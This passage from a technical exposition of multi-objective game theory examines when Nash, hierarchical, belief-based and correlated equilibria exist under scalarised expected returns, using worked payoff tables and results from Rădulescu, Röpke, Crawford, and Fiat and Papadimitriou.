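Small changes in the payoffs do not create an equilibrium either. Suppose every number in the table changes by up to 0.06, perhaps differently for the two players, while the utility formulas stay the same. Each average payoff then changes by at most 0.06, which changes the row player's utility by at most 0.49 and the column player's by less than 0.25. A gain is the difference between two utilities, so the gains change by at most 0.98 and 0.49. The sum $g_1 + 2g_2$ was at least 2 and can fall by at most 1.96, so it stays positive and at least one player can still gain.

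The same argument works if the players' utility functions differ from the assumed ones by less than 1/3 at every vector. Each gain then changes by less than 2/3 and the sum falls by less than 2, so there is still no equilibrium.

In the two-action game, the players come closest to an equilibrium when both mix evenly, but each can still gain 1.125 by changing strategy. That is about a third of the range of possible utilities, from 0.8 to 4.

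A gap of this kind exists whenever a finite game with continuous utility functions has no equilibrium. The larger of the players' gains from deviating is continuous on the compact set of profiles, so it has a minimum, which is above zero because no profile is an equilibrium. Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010) make the same point about games for money in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*. They suggest that the size of the gap measures how unstable a game is, and note that games with a gap of about 10% of the total value at stake are easy to find.

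### The same failure in games for money

Economists knew of this problem before anyone described it in terms of SER. Crawford's *Equilibrium without Independence* (1990) studied players who do not maximise expected utility. The title refers to the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Together with some milder axioms, it makes preferences linear in the probabilities, as Nash's proof requires.

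In Crawford's example, the row player wins an amount $a$ from the column player if both choose their first action and $b$ if both choose their second. Otherwise no money changes hands. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If $a$ and $b$ differ and at least one player has strictly quasiconvex preferences over lotteries, it has none in mixed strategies either.

Fiat and Papadimitriou use a cautious player who values a lottery at its average minus its variance. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and suppose the column player chooses the first action with probability $q$. For a cautious row player, the first action has an average of $q$ and a variance of $q(1-q)$, so its value is $q^2$. The second has an average of $2(1-q)$ and a variance of $4q(1-q)$, so its value is $2(1-q)(1-2q)$. When $q$ is about 0.42, both are worth about 0.18. An even mixture of them is worth only about 0.04, because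 it adds uncertainty about which prize is available. The row player therefore never mixes, even if the column player simply maximises average winnings, and the two players keep switching actions in response to each other without end.

This cautious player is an SER player in disguise. The variance of an amount $x$ is the average of $x^2$ minus the square of the average of $x$. Give the player the payoff vector $(x, -x^2)$, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the averages of its two entries. The average minus the variance is then

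$$m_1 + m_1^2 + m_2,$$

a non-linear utility function applied to an average vector. The function is also strictly quasiconvex, so the lemma of Ropke and colleagues applies to it. It explains why the case $a = b$ is an exception. When the prizes are equal and $q = 1/2$, both actions give the same even chance of the same prize. Their average vectors are equal, mixing costs nothing, and the usual equilibrium of matching pennies survives.

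Crawford remarks that his framework also covers vector outcomes if we reinterpret the preference functions. The direct cause of the failure is therefore that a player's utility is not linear in that player's own probabilities, which can happen even when the payoffs are money.

The number of objectives still matters under SER. With only one objective and a strictly increasing utility function, the strategy with the highest average also has the highest utility, whatever the function's shape, so Nash's theorem applies. With a second objective, two actions can be equally good in different ways, which is why mixing them lowers utility. In the game for money, the average squared payoff serves as the second objective.

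Whether convex or concave valuations guarantee an equilibrium also depends on whether players maximise or minimise. *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (2015) notes that when players minimise a cost, an equilibrium is guaranteed for convex valuations but may not exist for concave ones. Cautious players who add the variance to their expected cost have a concave valuation, so their games may also lack an equilibrium.

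### When both criteria give equilibria

Even if a game has equilibria under both ESR and SER, they may differ. In the game from Ropke and colleagues where both players always chose A under ESR, one player chose A with probability 0.55 under SER. Swapping the roles gives a second SER equilibrium. Ropke and colleagues conclude that the number of equilibria can differ between the criteria and that the two sets need not overlap.

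The paper says there are at least two equilibria under SER. There is also a third, in which both players choose A with probability about 0.896. It gives each player a utility of about 0.20, compared with 0.3025 in the other two and 0.1 in the ESR equilibrium. Since both players always have the same utility, they would agree that the first two equilibria are best, but they would still have to settle which of them mixes.

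Every pure equilibrium under SER is also an equilibrium under ESR, whatever the utility functions. If nobody randomises, the payoff vector is always the same, so its utility is the same under both criteria. When a pure profile is an equilibrium under SER, no player can gain by switching to another single action, and under ESR this means that no player can gain by switching to a mixture either.

The reverse can fail, because under SER a mixture may be better than every action in it. Ropke and colleagues show that the reverse holds when all the utility functions are quasiconvex, since a mixture is then never better than the best of its actions. In that case, the pure equilibria under SER are exactly those of the trade-off game.

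A third game from Rădulescu and colleagues shows how easy it is to miss the difference. It uses the same utility functions as the (Im)balancing act, with the sum of squares for the row player and the product for the column player. Both players again receive the same vector.

| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays L** | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| **Row plays M** | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
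| **Row plays R** | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

Rădulescu and colleagues list three pure equilibria under SER: both play L, both play M, or both play R. All three are equilibria under ESR, but only both playing M is an equilibrium under SER. If the row player plays L, the column player gets a utility of 4 from L and 2 from either of the other actions. However, playing L with probability 5/6 and M with probability 1/6 gives an average payoff of (3.5, 1.17), for a utility of about 4.08. If the row player plays R, the column player gets 3 from R but 3.125 from playing R three quarters of the time and M the rest. Comparing single actions is enough for the row player, whose utility is convex, but not for the column player, who prefers balanced payoffs and can gain by mixing actions.

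When both play M, they get (3, 2), and neither can get more of either objective by changing strategy alone, so this would be an equilibrium for any increasing utility functions. The pair of utility functions that left the (Im)balancing act without an equilibrium therefore allows one here. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the payoff table as well as the utility functions.

### How often equilibria are missing

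Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that if all players have strictly convex valuations of lotteries, almost no games have an equilibrium in which anyone mixes. "Almost no" means that if we draw the payoffs at random from a continuous range, the probability that the game has such an equilibrium is zero. The game with $a = b$ is an exception, but a small random error in its payoffs would almost certainly remove the equilibrium.

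Counting equations gives a similar result for vector games under SER. Suppose there are $d$ objectives and every player has a strictly quasiconvex utility function. A player who mixes $k$ actions can choose $k - 1$ probabilities freely, but is willing to mix only if all $k$ actions give the same average vector, which imposes $d(k-1)$ equations. Across all players, there are $d$ times as many equations as free probabilities. With two or more objectives, the equations have no solution unless the payoffs are special, so in almost all such games any equilibrium must be pure.

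For these players, the pure equilibria are those of the trade-off game, so we can ask how often a random trade-off game lacks one. A game with two players and two actions each lacks a pure equilibrium only when one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. If every payoff is an independent random draw, this happens in one game out of eight. Fiat and Papadimitriou report that in large random games the share without a pure equilibrium approaches $1/e$, or about 37%.

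Real situations are not random tables, and these figures assume that every player dislikes mixtures. Crawford reviews evidence on how common this dislike is, from experiments in which people choose between lotteries for money. In one experiment, by Coombs and Huang, people ranked two lotteries and a mixture of both. About 45% of observations were inconsistent with linear preferences. Of these, 59% fitted a liking for mixtures and 41% a dislike of them. Several later experiments found violations split roughly equally between the two. The subjects judged lotteries rather than long-run averages of several objectives, so this is only indirect evidence about SER, but it gives no reason to assume that everybody likes mixtures.

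A dislike of mixtures can also come from a later decision. Crawford cites a result by Kreps and Porteus that people who must make another choice before they learn how a lottery turns out will act as if they had quasiconvex preferences. A workshop partner could be in a similar position if they planned to buy a machine and had to choose between one that doubles the value of hours spent on chairs and one that does the same for tables. The partner's utility for an average vector would then be the larger of $2p_1 + p_2$ and $p_1 + 2p_2$, which is 7 at both (3, 1) and (1, 3) but only 6 at (2, 2). Each machine alone would make the utility a weighted sum, and choosing the better one makes it convex.

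It can also be hard to tell whether a particular game has an equilibrium. Fiat and Papadimitriou show that this question is NP-complete for two players who both value a lottery at its average minus its variance, so no known method answers it quickly for every large game. Since these players are SER players with two objectives, the general question for vector games under SER is at least as hard.

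## Utility functions and wider strategies that bring equilibrium back

It can be hard to tell whether a particular game has an equilibrium under SER, but some utility functions guarantee one. Ropke and colleagues prove that a finite vector game always has an equilibrium if every player's utility function is continuous and *quasiconcave*, meaning that a mixture of two payoff vectors is never worse than the worse of the two. The row player in the (Im)balancing act, who dislikes mixing L and R, violates this condition. With such players, an equilibrium exists again if they can choose from a wider set of strategies, but they must then judge the results differently.

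### Why quasiconcave utility is enough

The proof uses the infinite table described earlier, in which every mixed strategy counts as a single action. This makes the vector game a *continuous game*: each player picks a point from a compact set, and the payoffs vary continuously with the points. According to a theorem associated with Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan, such a game has an equilibrium in which each player picks one definite point if

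- every player's set of points is convex,
- every player's payoff is quasiconcave in that player's own choice.

Each point is a mixed strategy, so this is an ordinary mixed equilibrium of the vector game. The sets of mixed strategies are convex, so only the second condition remains to be checked.

Fix the other players' strategies, and suppose that strategy $s_i$ gives player $i$ the average vector $\mathbf{x}$ and strategy $t_i$ gives $\mathbf{y}$. Averages are linear in the player's own probabilities, so mixing the two strategies with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ gives $\lambda\mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}$. Because the utility function is quasiconcave,

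$$u_i(\lambda\mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}) \geq \min\{u_i(\mathbf{x}), u_i(\mathbf{y})\}.$$

If two strategies are best responses with utility $m$, quasiconcavity makes any mixture of them worth at least $m$. Since $m$ is the maximum, the mixture is also a best response. Best-response sets are therefore convex, and Kakutani's theorem applies as it did in Nash's proof. The idea is older than Nash. Crawford points out that von Neumann's 1928 theorem on two-player zero-sum games assumed only quasiconcavity.

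The two-action game in which both players used the sum of squares had no equilibrium. Keep its payoff table, but let both players use the product of the two objectives instead. If the row player chooses A with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$, the row player's average vector is $(p(1+q),\ (1-p)(2-q))$, which has a utility of

$$p(1-p)(1+q)(2-q).$$

This is highest at $p = 1/2$ whatever the column player does, and by the same calculation the column player's best choice is always $q = 1/2$. The game now has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players average (0.75, 0.75) and have a utility of about 0.56. This equilibrium cannot be identified from the trade-off game, where every cell has a zero on one objective and is therefore worth 0 to both players, so every profile is an equilibrium under ESR.

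The proof uses quasiconcavity only for average payoffs that the payoff table can produce. This matters when the utility is the product of the payoffs, which is quasiconcave if payoffs are never negative but not otherwise. For example, (−1, −1) and (1, 1) both have utility 1, but their midpoint, (0, 0), has utility 0. Rădulescu and colleagues set the utility to 0 whenever a payoff is negative, which makes the function quasiconcave everywhere.

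### How common is a taste for balance?

Ropke and colleagues describe a player with quasiconcave utility as preferring a moderate return on every objective to an extreme return on one. They consider this assumption sensible and note that economists often make it about consumers. The description is slightly too narrow, because a weighted sum is also quasiconcave and may well favour an extreme. Quasiconcavity also does not require diminishing returns. For example, the product of two payoffs is quasiconcave, yet it quadruples when both payoffs double.

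The assumption is natural when a player needs several things at once. If a commuter must keep both average cost and average travel time below certain limits, the acceptable averages form a convex set, so mixing two acceptable plans gives another acceptable plan. The assumption is much less natural when either of two achievements is enough. Suppose a workshop partner earns a bonus for averaging at least three hours a day on chairs or at least three on tables. Then (3, 1) and (1, 3) both earn the bonus, but their average, (2, 2), doesn't. Specialisation, bulk discounts and skills that improve with practice can all produce preferences like this.

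The theorem also requires every player's utility function to be quasiconcave. In the (Im)balancing act, one partner's preference for specialising removed the equilibrium, even though the other partner's utility function was quasiconcave. Quasiconcavity for every player is sufficient but not necessary, since the same two utility functions allowed an equilibrium with a different payoff table. Ropke and colleagues leave open which other assumptions would guarantee an equilibrium, and suggest looking at games with special payoff structures.

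### A hard limit on an average

Continuity matters as well. In the following game, constructed as an illustration, a company runs its service on either a fast but exposed server or a slow but protected one, and a hacker decides whether to attack. The company's payoff is a vector of speed and safety, while the hacker's is a single number.

| | Hacker attacks | Hacker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company uses the exposed server** | (1, −1); 1/2 | (1, 0); 0 |
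| **Company uses the protected server** | (0, 0); −1/2 | (0, 0); 0 |

Let $x$ be the probability that the company uses the exposed server and $c$ the probability that the hacker attacks. The company's average vector is $(x, -xc)$, and the hacker's average payoff is $c(x - 1/2)$. The company tolerates no breaches, so its utility is $x$ if average safety is at least 0 and −1 otherwise.

This utility function is quasiconcave over the set of averages the table can produce. For any positive $k$, the averages with utility of at least $k$ are those with speed of at least $k$ and no breaches, and they form a convex set. Yet the game has no equilibrium under SER. If the hacker never attacks, the company always uses the exposed server, and the hacker then prefers to attack. If the hacker attacks with any positive probability, the company never uses the exposed server, and the hacker then prefers to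 stop.

Both players always have a best response here, and their best-response sets are convex. But the company's best response does not have a closed graph, which Kakutani's theorem requires. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the company's best response stays at $x = 0$, but at $c = 0$ it jumps to $x = 1$.

This failure is milder than in the (Im)balancing act, where some player could always gain at least 2/3. If the hacker attacks with probability 0.01 and the company never uses the exposed server, the company can't gain by changing strategy, and the hacker can gain only 0.005. Making attacks even rarer brings the players arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, but they never reach one. In a game without an equilibrium but with continuous utility functions, the most any player could gain by changing strategy would have a minimum above zero.

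The equilibrium returns if the company accepts average safety down to $-\delta$, for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2. Its best response is then the smaller of 1 and $\delta/c$, which changes gradually with $c$. In equilibrium, $x = 1/2$ and $c = 2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the company uses the exposed server half the time, the hacker attacks 10% of the time, and average safety is exactly $-0.05$. Replacing the limit with a penalty also restores the equilibrium. If the company's utility is speed plus ten times safety, which is $x(1 - 10c)$, the equilibrium is again $x = 1/2$ and $c = 0.1$.

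The allowance works because of a general property called strict feasibility, which requires that, whatever the others do, every player has some strategy that satisfies the limit with room to spare. Shifting a little probability from any permitted strategy to that one gives a nearby strategy that stays permitted when the others change their behaviour slightly. So the set of permitted strategies can't suddenly shrink. In the original game, it shrinks from every value of $x$ to $x = 0$ alone as soon as attacks become possible.

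Economists usually model such situations as *abstract economies*, in which each player's permitted choices may depend on what the others choose. Debreu introduced these in 1952 to help prove that competitive markets have an equilibrium. Peleg and Sudhölter (1997) study abstract economies with compact and convex strategy sets, continuous quasiconcave payoffs, and permitted sets that are convex and vary continuously with the other players' choices. Every abstract economy in this class has an equilibrium. A vector game in which players have hard limits on their averages belongs to the class if the limits satisfy strict feasibility and the utility functions, leaving aside the limits, are continuous and quasiconcave.

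### Finding the pure equilibria

Players with quasiconvex utility functions never gain by mixing actions. An equilibrium still isn't guaranteed in general, but it's easier to look for one because the trade-off game has the same pure equilibria as the original game. Ropke and colleagues use this in an algorithm that applies each player's utility function to every cell, then checks the cells one at a time and keeps those where no player could do better by switching to another action. For two players with three actions each, that means nine cells and four possible switches per cell. Extra objectives add work only when the algorithm converts the vectors to utilities.

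If the algorithm finds no pure equilibrium, a mixed one may still exist, as in matching pennies with linear utility. When some utility functions aren't quasiconvex, the algorithm still finds every pure equilibrium under SER, but it may also list pure strategy profiles that aren't equilibria, so an analyst would have to check whether any player could gain by mixing.

These results also hold when some players use ESR and others use SER. A pure equilibrium for players who all use SER remains one if any of them switch to ESR. With quasiconvex utility functions, the pure equilibria are the same for every combination of criteria, so an analyst can find them without knowing which criterion each player uses. These results require the payoffs in each cell to be fixed. If chance decides the outcome, as with the commuter whose trips give (0, 2) or (2, 0), ESR and SER can differ even for a player who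 never randomises.

The connection also guarantees that a vector game has a pure equilibrium if its quasiconvex utility functions turn it into an ordinary game from a class that always has one. Ropke and colleagues cite one such class, which Robert Rosenthal described in 1973. Its players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and the payoff from each resource depends only on how many players use it. Suppose two workers each choose one of two workshops. The first workshop gives a worker (3, 0) alone or (2, 0) when shared, and the second gives (0, 3) or (0, 2). If both workers use the sum of squares as their utility function, a workshop is worth 9 alone and 4 shared, so going to different workshops is an equilibrium. It remains one under SER, although both workers dislike mixtures.

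### Vector games and continuous games

The conversion of vector games into continuous games also works in reverse. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) proves that any continuous game in which players choose from compact, convex sets in ordinary space has an equivalent vector game under SER. Each choice in the continuous game corresponds to one mixed strategy in the vector game and gives the same utility.

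They build it with a payoff table whose average vector lists the players' own probabilities. For two players with two actions each, the cell in which both choose their first action contains (1, 0, 1, 0). The first pair marks the first player's action, and the second pair marks the second player's. If the first player mixes evenly and the second chooses the first action a third of the time, the average vector is (1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3). A utility function of this vector can therefore be any continuous function of the players' probabilities.

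For example, suppose one player chooses $x$ and the other chooses $y$, both between −1 and 1, and the first player wins $2xy^2 - x^2 - y$ from the second. In the vector game, each player has two actions, which stand for −1 and 1, and mixing them gives the numbers in between. The original game's only equilibrium is $x \approx 0.397$ and $y \approx 0.630$, so in the vector game the players choose the action that stands for 1 with probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.81.

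The conversion needs closed and bounded sets of choices, and restricting a larger set to meet this requirement can change the equilibria. Röpke and colleagues demonstrate this with two firms that compete on price. In each of the game's two equilibria, one firm charges about 2.17 and the other about 25.16, for profits of about 724 and 609. Both equilibria survive when prices can range from 1 to 30. If the lowest permitted price is 4, both disappear and a new equilibrium appears in which each firm charges about 22.99 and earns about 673.

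This equivalence relates the missing equilibria to a problem game theorists already knew. A continuous game may have no equilibrium if each player must pick a single point. A known remedy is to let the players randomise over points.

### Drawing a strategy once and keeping it

In a vector game, a point is itself a mixed strategy, so randomising over points means holding a lottery over mixed strategies. In the 2023 paper, Röpke and colleagues call this a *hierarchical strategy*. The player draws a mixed strategy once and keeps it for the whole period of play. If two players draw from finite lists of strategies, with probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, player $i$'s expected utility is

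$$\sum_{s_1, s_2} \mu_1(s_1)\,\mu_2(s_2)\; u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(s_1, s_2)]\big).$$

The player averages vectors within a period of play, as under SER, and then averages utilities over the possible draws, as under ESR. The second average makes expected utility linear in the probabilities $\mu_i$, so mixtures of best responses are also best responses, even if a player strongly dislikes mixing from day to day. Glicksberg proved in 1952 that every continuous game has an equilibrium when players can randomise over points. Every vector game with continuous utility functions therefore has an equilibrium in hierarchical strategies.

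In the (Im)balancing act, the row player tosses a fair coin once and then plays L for ever or R for ever, while the column player always plays M. With $r$ and $c$ for the players' average scores, as before, the row player's utility against M is $8 + 2r^2$. This equals 10 for L and for R and is lower for anything in between. The column player faces $r = 1$ or $r = -1$ with equal chance and has an expected utility of

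$$4 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+c)^2 + (c-1)^2\right] = 3 - c^2,$$

which is highest at $c = 0$. So neither player can gain by changing strategy, and their utilities are 10 and 3. The coin has to be fair. If L were more likely than R, the column player would lean towards R, and the row player would then no longer be indifferent between L and R.

It also no longer matters who commits first. When the row player had to announce a single mixed strategy, the column player could limit the row player's utility to 8. Now the row player can announce a fair coin toss and get an expected utility of $10 + 2c^2$, which is at least 10. The column player can limit it to 10 by choosing $c = 0$.

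In the two-action game with the sum of squares, each player tosses a coin once to choose A or B, then keeps that action. They match with probability 1/2, so each gets a utility of 4 or 1 with equal chance, for an expected utility of 2.5. That is also their utility in the ESR equilibrium. More generally, when all the utility functions are convex, keeping one drawn action is at least as good as mixing actions from day to day. Any equilibrium of the trade-off game therefore becomes a hierarchical equilibrium if each player draws an action once and sticks to it.

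### Would someone who judges averages accept this?

The workshop averages (3, 1) if the coin selects L and (1, 3) if it selects R. The row partner's utility is 10 either way, so the partner has no reason to ignore the coin. The partner's utility would be 8, for an average of (2, 2), only if the coin were tossed again every day. But an owner of many such workshops, each with its own coin toss, would see an overall average of (2, 2), and would get a utility of 8 if that utility is the sum of squares of the overall average. The value of tossing once therefore depends on whether the player cares about the average within one run or across many.

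The column partner has a stronger complaint, because within a few days they would notice that the row partner always makes chairs, and could switch to tables, raising the utility from 3 to 4. The row partner would then want to switch too, and the cycle would start again. A hierarchical equilibrium is stable only if players can't react to what the others drew. Röpke and colleagues suggest it for cases in which agents commit to a strategy for a period and can't adjust it later. For example, each bidder might submit one mixed strategy to an automated auctioneer, which then runs many rounds without further input.

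Because utilities are averaged, finding a hierarchical equilibrium also requires knowing the players' attitudes to risk as well as how they rank average payoffs. Under SER, only the ranking matters. Suppose the column partner's utility were the cube of the product. This partner would rank average payoffs exactly as before. But against the row partner's single coin toss, M would now be worth $3^3 = 27$, while always playing L would give 0 or $4^3 = 64$ with equal chance, an average of 32. In the new equilibrium, each partner tosses a coin once to choose L or R and keeps to that choice.

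A hierarchical equilibrium can exist even when it allows a player's hard limit to be broken. The game between the company and the hacker has such an equilibrium, although the theorem doesn't cover discontinuous utility functions. The company chooses once, with equal probability, between always using the exposed server and never using it. The hacker chooses in the same way between always attacking and never attacking. In a quarter of cases, the company is therefore exposed to attack for the entire period. Its expected utility is still 0, because it is equally likely to use the exposed server unharmed, but a company that set a limit of zero breaches would be unlikely to accept offsetting one outcome against the other.

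### Equilibrium in beliefs

Economists who studied preferences without the independence axiom looked for another way to restore equilibrium. Crawford argues that there is little reason to assume players are as uncertain about their own actions as their opponents are. In an *equilibrium in beliefs*, each player has a probability distribution over the opponent's actions, which may combine any of the opponent's best responses. The players needn't randomise. In matching pennies, X may know which side X will show, as long as Y considers both sides equally likely.

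An equilibrium in beliefs exists in every finite two-player game whose players have continuous preferences. Crawford proves this by replacing each set of strategies that a player considers at least as good as a given one with its *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains it. The altered preferences are quasiconcave, so the altered game has a Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium in beliefs of the original game. If the original preferences are already quasiconcave, nothing changes and the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. *Epistemic Conditions for Equilibrium in Beliefs without Independence* (1996) takes an earlier result on what players must know about each other for their beliefs to form an equilibrium and extends it to many players who don't maximise expected utility.

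Applied to SER, this gives different utilities from hierarchical strategies:

| | (Im)balancing act: row player, column player | Two-action game: each player |
|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical equilibrium** | 10, 3 | 2.5 |
| **Equilibrium in beliefs** | 10, 4 | 2.25 |

In the (Im)balancing act, the column player believes that L and R are equally likely and treats this uncertainty as a mixture within the average. The expected vector is (2, 2), which is worth 4. But if one row player has settled on L, the long-run average is (3, 1), and the column player gets only 3. When both partners judge the same average, $u_1 + 2u_2$ always equals 16, so no single pair can have utilities of 10 and 4.

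An equilibrium in beliefs is possible in a large population. Suppose half of all workshops have a row partner who always makes chairs and half have one who always makes tables. Column partners move to a random workshop every day. Each row partner averages (3, 1) or (1, 3), worth 10, and each column partner averages (2, 2), worth 4. No player randomizes between strategies, and none gains by changing strategy. For players who judge long-run averages, equilibrium in beliefs therefore makes most sense when they keep meeting new opponents.

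### Judging one's own coin toss

A player who randomises against a randomising opponent faces two lotteries. Game theorists usually multiply the probabilities and treat the two as one lottery, but Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, consider players who keep them separate. Suppose a player imagines making their own draw first. For each action, the player finds the sure amount of money that would be as good as the lottery created by the opponent's strategy. Any two actions that are best responses have the same sure amount, so tossing a coin between them makes no difference. Best-response sets are therefore convex, and every finite two-player game has an equilibrium if both players reason this way.

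The order matters because, if the player imagines the opponent drawing first, the player's own coin toss comes after each of the opponent's actions, and a dislike of mixtures can matter again. Dekel and colleagues construct a game with no equilibrium in which one player reasons this way and the other maximises expected utility. They also prove that a player who reasons this way has convex best-response sets in every game only if that player maximises expected utility. They couldn't establish whether equilibrium can be guaranteed in some other way for players with different preferences.

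Equilibrium returns if players imagine the result of their own random draw before judging the payoffs, but they then gain nothing from variety. The athlete in the shared gym, for example, would value an even split between running and lifting no more than always doing the better one. This reasoning suits someone who draws once and lives with the result, but not someone whose probabilities describe how often to do each thing.

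Players who randomize may also be unwilling to accept the result. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who is indifferent between two lotteries but prefers tossing a coin to decide between them. Once the coin has landed, this person would rather toss it again. Crawford reports Jerry Green's argument that others can exploit this inconsistency by offering a series of gambles that leaves the person clearly worse off than refusing them all. Green concluded that preferences should be quasiconvex, but the existence theorem needs them to be quasiconcave. Mark Machina replied that the risks a person has already taken should count in later choices, which removes the reason to toss again. Dekel and colleagues show that this conflicts with the usual practice of analysing a game backwards from its final decisions.

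The athlete mostly escapes the difficulty, because one session hardly affects an average over many months and the athlete can alternate between running and lifting without tossing a coin. For one-off decisions, Dekel and colleagues find that if people judge lotteries the same way before and after the toss, guaranteeing an equilibrium they will carry out leads to assuming both conditions. The value of a mixture must then lie between the values of its parts.

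Weighted sums are continuous and both quasiconcave and quasiconvex, and so are some non-linear utility functions of vectors. Take a company that judges its servers by the number of videos they process per unit of energy over a month. One setting processes 100 videos a day with 20 units of energy, a ratio of 5, and another processes 60 with 10 units, a ratio of 6. Using each setting on half the days averages 80 videos and 15 units a day, so the value under SER is about 5.33. Under ESR it would be 5.5, the average of the two daily ratios. The ratio has all three properties as long as energy use is always positive. If every player has a utility function of this kind, an equilibrium under SER always exists, and the pure equilibria are those of the trade-off game.

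## Correlated equilibrium with vector payoffs

With hierarchical strategies, each player runs a separate lottery. A mediator can instead run one lottery for everybody and privately recommend an action to each player. The lottery is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by departing from the recommendations while the others follow them. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Every finite game with single-number payoffs has such an equilibrium. Under SER, whether one exists depends on how players average their payoffs across recommendations and on whether a player who disobeys may mix actions.

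### How a mediator works

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the example of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

There are two pure Nash equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other drives on. In the mixed equilibrium, each swerves with probability 2/3 and averages about 4.67. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells without a crash uniformly at random and tells each driver only their own action. A driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and swerving gives 6. A driver who hears "swerve" considers the other equally likely to swerve or drive on, so obeying gives 4 on average and driving on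 gives 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5.

In general, let $\sigma(a)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends the action profile $a$. A player's departure is a rule $\delta_i$ that assigns an action to each recommendation. The lottery $\sigma$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every such rule,

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\, p_i(a) \;\geq\; \sum_a \sigma(a)\, p_i(\delta_i(a_i),\, a_{-i}).$$

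Any Nash equilibrium meets this condition. If the mediator draws each player's action independently from the equilibrium strategies, a player learns nothing about the others' actions from a recommendation, and obeying it is a best response. Nash's theorem therefore also guarantees a correlated equilibrium. In *Existence of Correlated Equilibria*, Hart and Schmeidler prove the same result by linear duality, without relying on Nash equilibria.

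Aumann also proves that a player can check each recommendation separately for a profitable deviation. The player's average payoff is the sum of the payoffs after each recommendation, weighted by how often it comes. A profitable switch after one recommendation is therefore profitable overall if the player follows all the others, and if no single switch is profitable, no combination of them is either.

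### One signal or many

Under ESR, a correlated equilibrium of a vector game is a correlated equilibrium of its trade-off game, so one always exists. Under SER with non-linear utility, the two ways of testing the recommendations can give different results, because the utility of an overall average is not a weighted sum of the utilities after each recommendation. Rădulescu and colleagues therefore define two versions of correlated equilibrium.

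In a *single-signal* correlated equilibrium, a player judges each recommendation separately. For every recommendation $a_i$ that player $i$ may receive and every alternative action $b_i$,

$$u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \mid a_i]\big) \;\geq\; u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \mid a_i]\big).$$

The averages are over what the others may do, given that player $i$ received $a_i$. In a *multi-signal* correlated equilibrium, a player judges the average over all recommendations. For every rule $\delta_i$,

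$$u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(a)]\big) \;\geq\; u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(\delta_i(a_i), a_{-i})]\big).$$

Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate the single-signal version with an electricity price that stays fixed for an hour or more while households decide every ten minutes whether to run a task. The households' utility over that period doesn't depend on prices that might have occurred but didn't. The multi-signal version suits players who receive a new recommendation every round and care about the long-run average.

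A Nash equilibrium under SER is always a multi-signal equilibrium, because any rule for disobeying independent recommendations amounts to playing some other mixed strategy. But it need not be a single-signal equilibrium. In the earlier game where one player chose A with probability 0.55 and the other always chose A, the mixing player is sometimes told to play B. Considering that recommendation alone, the player would get (0, 1) from B, which is worth 0, and (1, 0) from A, which is worth 0.1. The player would therefore disobey, even though the mixture as a whole is a best response.

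### The (Im)balancing act has no multi-signal equilibrium

Rădulescu and colleagues prove this informally, by arguing that at least one player always has a reason to disobey. The scores used earlier, 1 for L, 0 for M and −1 for R, give a more explicit proof. Let $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ be the average scores that the mediator recommends to the row and column players. If both obey, the row player's utility is $8 + 2(\bar r + \bar c)^2$ and the column player's is $4 - (\bar r + \bar c)^2$. Both utilities depend only on the two averages, so coordinating the recommendations from day to day makes no difference.

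The row player can ignore the mediator and always play L or always play R. The better of these gives $8 + 2(1 + |\bar c|)^2$, so the row player will obey the mediator only if $|\bar r + \bar c|$ is at least $1 + |\bar c|$. Since $\bar r$ lies between −1 and 1, this is possible only if the mediator always recommends L or always recommends R to the row player.

Suppose the mediator always recommends L to the row player. Then $\bar c$ cannot be negative, so $\bar r + \bar c$ is at least 1 and the column player gets at most 3, but would get 4 by always playing R. The same argument applies, with L and R exchanged, if the mediator always recommends R to the row player. So in every case someone disobeys. The proof uses only departures to a single constant action, so it holds whether or not the players may mix.

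### Testing the published single-signal example

For the single-signal version, Rădulescu and colleagues propose a lottery that recommends (L, M) with probability 0.75 and (R, M) with probability 0.25. The column player is always told to play M, so the row player gets 10 from either L or R and 8 from M. No mixture is worth more than 10, so the row player follows the recommendation.

The column player knows only that the row player will play L three times out of four. The average payoff vectors from L, M and R are then (3.5, 0.5), (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), with utilities of 1.75, 3.75 and 3.75. No single action has a higher utility than M, so the lottery satisfies the published definition.

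But the definition doesn't consider mixtures. If the column player responds to M by playing M half the time and R half the time, the average vector is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2.5,\, 1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5,\, 2.5) = (2, 2),$$

which is worth 4. The column player gains 0.25 by disobeying. Rădulescu and colleagues don't make this check, although they allow mixed strategies in their definition of a Nash equilibrium and let the learning agents in their experiments mix after a recommendation.

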